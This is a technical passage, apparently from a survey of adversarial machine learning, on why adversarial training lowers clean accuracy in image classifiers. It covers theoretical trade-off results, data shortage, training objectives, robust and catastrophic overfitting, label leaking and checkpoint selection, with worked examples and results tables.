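*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

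With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, after which the average has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of x₁.

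Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, and the budget ε is at least 2η, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The feature x₁ is wrong in 5% of clean examples, and the classifier can be wrong on only 1% of all clean examples, so it must follow the weak features instead of x₁ in at least four fifths of that 5%. Under attack, x₁ is right and the weak features are wrong in 95% of examples. These look just like clean examples of the other class in which x₁ is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all examples. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% with or without an attack.

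More data cannot help here, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the bound depends on several assumptions. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. If the attack budget ε were smaller than η, the weak features could remain useful under attack. With η = 0.06 and ε = 0.03, for example, their average is still right 99.9% of the time. The bound also assumes that the task has no other robust features that could determine the label when x₁ is wrong.

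Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give a starker example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The correct classifier makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can make it wrong everywhere. A classifier that always answers "positive" is 50% accurate with or without an attack, and no classifier can be more accurate under attack.

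It is harder to establish whether real pictures are like this. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to the weakest ones. Ordinary training on just the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results match the prediction, but a linear classifier can't combine pixels into shapes, and classifying by shape might be both accurate and robust.

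People can recognise pictures despite changes too small to notice. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, take this as evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, the conflict between robustness and accuracy might affect only the last few points of accuracy, which is about the size of the loss we are trying to explain.

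Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested for conflict by measuring how far apart the classes are. For each picture they found the nearest training picture of a different class, using ℓ∞ distance on the 0-to-1 scale. These are the smallest distances:

| Dataset | Between training pictures | Between test and training pictures | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
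|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Every distance is more than twice the perturbation budget. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

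If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each picture to the class with the nearest member. Changing a picture by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy is not inherent in these datasets.

But this argument depends on the distance to every possible picture of a class, and researchers have only a sample. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while twice the budget is only 0.12. Even a sample of 10,000 examples would almost certainly contain no opposite-class pair within 0.12 of each other. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the full distribution is not separated, because its normal distributions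 overlap, but measuring a sample would not reveal that.

Their measurements rule out only a simple kind of conflict, where pictures of different classes lie within reach of the same attack. The wide spacing also means a flexible network could memorise the training examples in the artificial task and classify all of them correctly under attack. So 100% training accuracy, whether clean or robust, is not evidence against a conflict.

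### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that adversarial training can raise clean error even when the best classifier is both accurate and robust. In their example, the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, which a straight line fits perfectly. The few others lie slightly to one side of a whole number, where the line is slightly wrong.

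Ordinary training on 40 examples finds a curve close to the line, which also fits steps missing from the training set. Adversarial training has to flatten the curve around each training point, and the resulting, more complicated curve has large errors on the missing steps. With 25,000 examples, the training set covers every step, and adversarial training gives lower clean error than ordinary training. The training problem is convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain the errors with 40 examples. Adding random nearby points instead of the worst ones also raised clean error when there were few examples.

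The 2020 paper explains how correctly labeled extra examples can do this. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), also correctly labeled 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 1). The weight on x₁ is now closer to its true value, but the weight on x₂, which was exactly right, is now off by ½.

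Whether the extra example helps depends on how much the inputs vary in the test data. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and variances v₁ and v₂, the expected squared error changes from v₁ to (v₁ + v₂)/4. When v₁ = v₂ = 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, but when v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

For any such linear problem, the extra examples reduce the clean error by:

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

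Here v is the change that the extra examples make to the fitted weights, w is the part of the true weights still missing afterwards, and Σ is the covariance of the test inputs. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75. If there is enough data for the examples together to determine every weight, w is zero and the extra examples cannot increase the error.

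To test this on real images, Raghunathan's team trained WideResNet-40-2 networks on between a fortieth and all of the CIFAR-10 training set, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. All the networks reached 100% clean training accuracy. The drop in clean test accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, as the data explanation predicts. However, the experiment used at most 50,000 images and half the usual budget, so the claim that the drop would eventually reach zero is an extrapolation.

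Tsipras and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were more. The two results are compatible if the drop in accuracy first grows with the size of the training set and then shrinks. Raghunathan's team did find that adversarial training sometimes raised accuracy slightly with about 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. They also cite a theoretical study by Min and others in which the drop grows and then shrinks to zero if the attack is weak, but persists even with unlimited data if it is strong.

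On MNIST the disagreement seems to come from optimisation. Raghunathan's team changed how the weights were initialised and then found no loss of clean accuracy with the full training set. They attribute the earlier loss to an adversarially trained network that had not converged.

Robust self-training adds training data without more hand labelling. A standard network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original images. For linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan's team prove that the method's clean error is never higher than the standard fit's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

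They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, a WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard, with extra pictures | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD), with extra pictures | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES, with extra pictures | 89.7 | 63.1 |

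The last two rows should be compared with the standard network that was also trained on the extra pictures. Against that baseline, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points, down from 7.9, and TRADES lowers it by 6.7 points, down from 11.2. Using eleven times as many pictures thus removed about two fifths of the loss for both methods, which is good evidence that a shortage of data causes a large part of it. The rest could come from a conflict, the objective, errors in the generated labels, or a need for still more pictures. The later gains from generated images, described earlier, also suggest that a shortage of data contributes, but without matched standard networks they can't show how far the loss has fallen.

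If overfitting causes the loss, a regulariser should also reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which narrowed the clean gap in every adversarially trained network they tested. These are the results on SVHN with a dropout rate of 0.5:

| Training | Clean test, no dropout (%) | Clean test, dropout (%) | Clean gap, no dropout | Clean gap, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.85 | 96.66 | 4.15 | 3.34 |
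| Adversarial (PGD) | 91.68 | 93.05 | 5.11 | −0.14 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85 | 94.10 | 7.48 | 0.48 |

Dropout also raised robust accuracy, from 54.17% to 57.90% with PGD training and from 54.37% to 62.41% with TRADES. But it raised the standard network's clean accuracy too, so the clean accuracy lost to PGD training fell only from 4.17 to 3.61 points. Dropout also lowered the PGD-trained network's clean training accuracy (test accuracy plus gap) from 96.79% to 92.91%. With dropout, this network fits its training images 7.09 points worse than the standard network, and its gap is 3.48 points smaller. The remaining loss on SVHN therefore comes from poorer fit, not from the gap that dropout reduced.

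On CIFAR-10, with a dropout rate of 0.2, the clean gap of the PGD-trained network narrowed only from 16.33 to 14.51 points. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank from 10.30 to 8.67 points, and a wider gap still accounted for nearly all of the remaining drop.

### Limits of the network or the training objective

A linear model shows why adversarial training can fit worse than training with noise of the same size. Suppose the model predicts w · x and the label is y. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move every input in whichever direction increases the error, so input i adds ε|wᵢ|. The largest absolute error is:

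max |w · (x + δ) − y| = |w · x − y| + ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Independent Gaussian noise instead gives an average squared error of:

E[(w · (x + δ) − y)²] = (w · x − y)² + σ²‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. The attacker's contributions all add up, whereas the contributions of random noise mostly cancel.

If a model gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized input a weight of 0.01, an attacker can shift its prediction by 0.96 at ε = 8/255. Noise with σ = 8/255 typically shifts it by only 0.017. If the model instead had a single weight of 0.55, both the attacker and typical noise would shift the prediction by about 0.017.

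Adversarial training therefore heavily penalizes models that spread their weight over many inputs, and it can push small weights to exactly zero, whereas noise shrinks weights smoothly. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the correct score by η on average but lets an attacker lower it by 2η, so adversarial training drops the weak features. Gaussian noise with σ = 2η would barely affect them, because it raises each feature's variance only from 1 to 1.0036.

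TRADES lets the experimenter choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but an attacker can change. The PGD-trained network above has a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%, so its boundary error is 41.5%. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

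clean loss + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

D measures how far the attack moves the output from the output on the clean picture. The weight β works as a dial. At β = 0 this is ordinary training, and a very large β favours a network that gives the same answer to everything. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight with a parameter λ that works in the opposite direction.)

Yang and colleagues tried three settings of β. Their results also allow the cost to be split into poorer fit and a wider gap:

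| Dataset and training | Clean test (%) | Robust test (%) | Cost | Fall in training accuracy | Growth of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.51 | 43.51 | 10.30 | 0.16 | 10.14 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 8.85 | 0.24 | 8.61 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 8.26 | 0.22 | 8.04 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 9.35 | 1.07 | 8.28 |
| Restricted ImageNet, PGD | 90.33 | 82.25 | 3.14 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
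| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES β = 1 | 92.27 | 79.90 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES β = 3 | 90.75 | 82.28 | 2.72 | 1.98 | 0.74 |
| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES β = 6 | 88.92 | 82.13 | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.17 |

On CIFAR-10, the network fits nearly all its clean training images at every setting, and clean test accuracy falls mostly because the gap between training and test accuracy widens. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β worsens the fit to the training images, which accounts for almost all of the lost clean accuracy at β = 6. Raising β from 3 to 6 on that dataset lowered clean accuracy by 1.83 points without improving robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 increased both clean and robust accuracy, so a higher β doesn't always trade clean accuracy for robustness.

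Network size also affects how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed completely when trained adversarially, as described earlier, and Yang and colleagues found a milder case on MNIST. With β = 6, their smaller network lost 1.66 points of clean accuracy and 2.50 points of clean training accuracy. The larger network gained 0.08 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.39 points of clean training accuracy. Both networks had the same data and objective, so the smaller network's loss came from its size.

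Adding clean images to each training batch is a simpler way to change the objective. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each CIFAR-10 batch clean, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72% and robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. This change traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy, so it gives no evidence that the original objective lowered accuracy unnecessarily.

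### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, tried to use adversarial examples to improve clean accuracy on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, scored 78.2% after training only on adversarial examples, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Finishing the training on clean images recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With the same schedule, the larger EfficientNet-B7 scored 0.3 points higher than it did with ordinary training.

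"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" suggests that the cause is a mismatch in batch normalisation, like the one described earlier for noisy pictures. If a unit's average activation is 0 on clean pictures and 1 on adversarial ones, an evenly mixed batch gives an average of 0.5, which is wrong for both. The paper's method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of picture, with separate normalisation layers for each, and shares all other layers. After training, the network uses the shared layers and the normalisation layers for clean pictures.

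With AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. Networks larger than B4 gained at least 0.6 points, while those smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4. This supports the idea that limited network capacity causes part of the usual drop in clean accuracy, since larger networks can make better use of the extra examples. The reported gains are slightly overstated because each network's result uses the attack strength that worked best for it.

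AdvProp also takes far more computation than ordinary training. With a five-step attack, each batch needs about seven gradient calculations instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp did much worse when its training was cut to 15 epochs to match the computation used in ordinary training. So the gain in accuracy depends on extra computation that the standard network did not get.

Adversarial training can also improve language models' performance on clean text. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes adversarial changes to word embeddings while fine-tuning a pretrained model. On unaltered text from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it raised the overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. Regularisation is a plausible reason for the gain, because a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset can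 easily overfit.

This benefit may not require a worst-case attack. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, compares FreeLB with a penalty for inconsistent predictions that takes less compute. Both gave the same ranking score, 57.53. This is one result on one task, but it suggests that studies of adversarial fine-tuning should include a simple consistency penalty as a control.

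Another factor is whether an adversarial example still looks like it could occur in the data. Natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part is often called the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that searching only on the manifold also finds examples the network gets wrong. If the manifold is unknown, a generative network can approximate it.

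Training on these on-manifold examples improved clean accuracy. That makes sense, because it amounts to adding difficult but realistic data, close to pictures that could appear in the test set. In the same paper, improving a fixed network's generalisation with more training data did not reduce its robustness to ordinary attacks. Accuracy and robustness can therefore rise together, but showing that adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy would require a comparison with standard training on the same data.

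Rotations and small shifts give a similar result, probably because they also produce realistic pictures. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for each picture. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Training on random rotations and shifts gave 95.1% clean accuracy, so choosing the worst ones had little effect on clean accuracy.

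### Recent methods as tests of the explanations

If a new method raises clean accuracy without lowering robustness, using the same data and network, then some of the accuracy lost under the old objective must have been lost unnecessarily. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Robust Alignment*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They selected training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could cause it to misclassify. They then weakened the training attacks on these images to 0.8/255 or removed them.

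Robust accuracy hardly changed in either case, and a suitably weakened attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on pictures near the boundary thus seem to lower clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness. Neither a conflict in the data nor a shortage of data would explain this by itself. The baseline in this test already trained on misclassified pictures without attacking them, so the result may not hold exactly for ordinary PGD training.

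Their full method, RAAT, adds a consistency penalty. RAAT attacks two augmented versions of the same picture, blends the results, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. For a simple Gaussian model, they prove that a moderate number of unlabelled examples can close the gap between the lower bounds on standard and robust error. This result supports the data explanation, while RAAT's experiment on boundary pictures supports the objective explanation.

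Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, separate the two objectives completely. One copy of the network trains on clean pictures and another on adversarial ones, each with its own optimiser settings. A third copy keeps a running average of their weights:

θ ← 0.999 θ + 0.001 (γ θ_adv + (1 − γ) θ_clean)

After an initial period, both training copies restart from this average at regular intervals. Wang's team report a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than joint training gives, using an ordinary loss function and without making the final network larger. This suggests that part of the usual drop in clean accuracy comes from optimising both objectives at once. But averaging weights over many steps often improves a network on its own, so a fair baseline for Generalist++ should use the same averaging.

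A third method limits which weights adversarial training can change. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet. In a ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, the 5% of weights with the largest adversarial gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. The paper's method, SAFT, adversarially trains only these weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

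With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, SAFT had 3.04 points more clean accuracy and 2.83 points more robust accuracy under 20-step PGD than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. SAFT trained 3.1 million weights, compared with LoRA's 4.7 million. It also had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network. SAFT and LoRA used the same data and pretrained network, so the choice of trainable weights alone changed both accuracies by about 3 points, and at least that much of LoRA's clean-accuracy loss is avoidable.

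Wang, Ding and Wang go further and argue that robustness resides in this small set of weights. To test this, they set some of the weights in an adversarially trained ViT-B to zero:

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 43.60 |
| Random 5% | 81.83 | 39.48 |
| 5% with the largest adversarial gradients | 29.82 | 3.70 |

Removing the selected weights destroys robust accuracy, but it also removes most of the clean accuracy, leaving 29.82%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the fall in clean accuracy alone would have brought it down to that level or lower. The experiment shows that these weights matter a great deal to the whole network, but not that they are specific to robustness.

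## Train-test gaps and overfitting to adversarial examples

The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training also depends on when training stops. In the second half of a typical CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy can fall by 8 points while clean test accuracy rises slightly.

Four curves plotted against the number of epochs show how these gaps develop: clean and robust accuracy, each on training data and on test data. The clean or robust gap is the distance between the training and test curves for that accuracy. If both robust curves are rising, the network is still getting better at resisting the attack, however wide the gap. If the robust training curve rises while the robust test curve falls, the network is overfitting to adversarial examples made from its training images, which is called robust overfitting. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*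 (Li and Li, 2023) also uses that term for a large robust gap, which can occur without any fall in robust test accuracy.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, when its robust training accuracy was about 60%. By epoch 200, robust training accuracy had risen to 84% and robust test accuracy had dropped to 43%. Rice and colleagues measured a peak robust test accuracy of 53.3% for the same architecture in a nearly identical run. Taking the two runs together, robust training accuracy rose by about 24 points while robust test accuracy fell by about 10, widening the gap between them from about 7 points to 41.

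### Robust overfitting in the study by Rice, Wong and Kolter

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

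The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table lists accuracies converted from their error rates. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset, attack and training | Robust test, best (%) | Robust test, end (%) | Clean test, best (%) | Clean test, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, PGD | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
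| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, PGD | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, PGD | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, single-step | 46.3 | 40.2 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, PGD | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, PGD | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, PGD | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

In six of the eight rows, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls, so someone who tracks only clean test accuracy would see nothing wrong and keep training.

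Robust test error rose most on ImageNet, from 62.7% to 85.5%, but this experiment was also the least typical. Rice's team took an already robust, released ResNet-50 and trained it further at a low learning rate. Its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.3 points over the last five epochs, so part of the rise in robust error may be due to instability rather than steady overfitting. Robust error rose even more for an ImageNet network trained against ℓ2 attacks, from 63.0% to 94.8%, though the paper gives the perturbation limit for that network as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

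Rice and colleagues tried several schedules that lowered the learning rate gradually, but none helped. Each gave a smoother curve of robust test accuracy with a lower peak. The drop in learning rate also does not fully explain the overfitting, because on SVHN the overfitting began before the first drop.

Larger networks also overfit. A WideResNet of twice the usual width peaked at 58.2% robust accuracy and ended training at 51.2%, compared with 56.8% and 48.6% at the usual width. Widening the network improved both figures, while training it for longer lowered final robust accuracy. Both changes let a network fit its training data more closely, so excess capacity alone does not explain the overfitting.

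### How the choice of checkpoint changes the cost

Suppose a standard network has 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network above is then 8.9 points lower at its most robust checkpoint and 8.4 points lower at the end of training. The 0.5-point difference doesn't depend on the standard network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ attacks, choosing the most robust checkpoint rather than the final one increases the drop in clean accuracy by 1.4 points. With ℓ2 attacks it reduces the drop by 2.4 points, and on ImageNet it reduces it by 13.5.

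These changes are mostly small, but they matter when two methods differ by a point or two. They also come with large changes in robustness, so clean and robust accuracy must be measured on the same checkpoint.

Checkpoint choice once made a new method look better than it was. TRADES had a published robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. Under the same attack, the best PGD-trained checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, and its clean accuracy was 2 points higher than that of the best TRADES checkpoint. The table lists 45.0% for the best TRADES checkpoint because that figure comes from Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger attack.

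That affects a comparison in the previous section, where Raghunathan and colleagues list 55.4% robust accuracy for TRADES and 45.8% for PGD training. The PGD figure matches the one Mądry's team published, probably for a network trained to the end, so much of the 9.6-point difference may come from the choice of checkpoint.

Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test data biases its reported accuracy upward, because the top score is partly luck. On 10,000 test pictures, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.5 points. If 100 equally good checkpoints had independent errors of that size, the top score would be about 1.25 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same predictions, so the real bias is smaller.

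To avoid this overfitting, Rice and colleagues used a validation set. They held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the PreActResNet-18 checkpoint that was most accurate on the attacked images. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test data. Attacking the 1,000 extra images adds about 2% to the computation of each epoch. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect an 8-point drop in robust accuracy but too large to rank two neighbouring checkpoints.

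Researchers comparing clean accuracy should fix the rule for choosing checkpoints before they see the test results. Reporting clean and robust accuracy for both the checkpoint chosen on validation data and the last one takes almost no extra work and shows how much the conclusion depends on the rule.

### Catastrophic overfitting and label leaking

Some failures come from the attack used in training and not from a shortage of training pictures. They mostly affect single-step training, which saves computation by using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel value by the full budget at once:

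x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step adversarial examples suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this drop to nearly 0% with the gradual decline of robust overfitting. The drop is hard to notice in the training log because accuracy there is measured on single-step examples, and it rises. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report in *SORA* that this single-step accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy.

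They attacked such a network, trained at 8/255, with single steps of different sizes. It did well when the step was 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. It had learned to classify correctly at the distance where training examples always landed, but it misclassified inputs between there and the clean example. PGD finds those inputs because it takes small steps.

Catastrophic overfitting can make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at several perturbation budgets, testing each network at the budget used to train it. When the budget increased from 8/255 to 10/255, clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 82.6%, while robust accuracy fell from 44.0% to 0.07%. Clean accuracy rose because the network had lost its robustness. A larger budget should make training harder, so a sudden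 9-point gain in clean accuracy is a warning sign.

But catastrophic overfitting doesn't always leave clean accuracy intact. Teymourian and colleagues say it does, yet their FGSM-trained network has only 36.5% clean accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, compared with 84.9% for their method. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the FGSM-trained network reaches 16.0% and their method reaches 57.3%.

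Catastrophic overfitting takes little computation to detect. Rice and colleagues point out that a PGD attack on one batch of training images reveals it, whereas robust overfitting doesn't show on training data at all. Teymourian's team propose an earlier warning that compares two gradients single-step training already calculates, one before the attack step and one after it. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the loss is close to linear and a single step is an adequate attack. In their CIFAR-10 run, the gradients began to diverge about 50 weight updates before a gap opened between accuracy under single-step attacks and accuracy under PGD.

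Label leaking also makes accuracy on single-step examples exceed clean accuracy, but for a different reason. The attack uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the perturbation can reveal the label. For a linear model with weights w and labels y of +1 and −1, the attack adds −ε · y · sign(w) to each picture, so every picture of one class receives the same pattern and every picture of the other class receives its negative. A more flexible network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise the pattern, which makes clean pictures harder to classify than perturbed ones because they lack it.

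Computing the single-step attack from the network's own prediction instead of the correct label tests for label leaking. The perturbation then contains no information about the correct label beyond that prediction, so accuracy should fall to the clean accuracy or below. The two failures can occur together, so a PGD test is also needed whenever single-step accuracy exceeds clean accuracy.

Even PGD can fail to find existing adversarial examples if training has made the network's gradients uninformative. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) found in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* that single-step training often produced networks that resisted gradient-based attacks but had no robustness to an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

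| Clean test accuracy | Single-step accuracy | PGD accuracy, training data | PGD accuracy, test data | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Close to training | Underfitting | Train longer or use a larger network |
| Steady | Below clean | High and rising | Much lower, not falling | Large robust gap | Try more data |
| Steady or rising slightly | Below clean | Rising | Falling | Robust overfitting | Choose an earlier checkpoint by validation |
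| Higher than expected, or erratic | Jumps, may pass clean | Collapses | Collapses | Catastrophic overfitting | Change the training attack |
| Steady | Above clean | Any | Any | Possible label leaking | Attack with the predicted label, then PGD |
| Steady | High | High | High, but a gradient-free attack succeeds | Hidden gradients | Report the lower accuracy |

### Why clean generalisation can survive while robust generalisation fails

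One explanation for the train-test gap is that robust classification needs more data than standard classification. Schmidt and others proved this for simple artificial tasks in 2018, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's established results.

Suppose each picture has 10,000 values, each equal to 0.1 · y plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. The classifier weights each value by the average of y times that value over n training examples. An ℓ∞ attack can change every value by up to 0.05. This at most halves the signal, so a classifier with perfect weights would still almost always be right under attack, and accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this setup.

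| Training examples (n) | Robust training accuracy (%) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.9 | 16 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

With ten examples, each weight has a true part of 0.1 and a chance error of about 0.32. On a clean test picture, the errors mostly cancel because the picture's noise is unrelated to them. But an attacker can shift each value in the direction that does the most harm given its weight, which makes the errors add up. The training pictures are still classified correctly under attack because the weights include their noise. The shortage of data therefore produces perfect robust training accuracy, excellent clean test accuracy and very poor robust test accuracy.

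Li and Li describe another way to reach the same combination. Start with a classifier that is accurate on clean pictures but easy to attack, and add a list of the training pictures:

f(x) = yᵢ if x lies within ε of training picture xᵢ, and f_clean(x) otherwise

This classifier labels every attacked training picture correctly because the attack can't move a picture out of the region around the original. Most new pictures fall outside those regions, so they get the clean classifier's labels, which are accurate when there is no attack but easy for an attack to change.

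They prove that a network needs at most about N · D extra weights to do this for N training pictures with D values each, while a network that is robust on new pictures can need a number of weights that grows exponentially with D. Memorising would then be far easier than learning to be robust. They also prove that adversarial training leads a small two-layer network to memorise in this way on one kind of artificial data.

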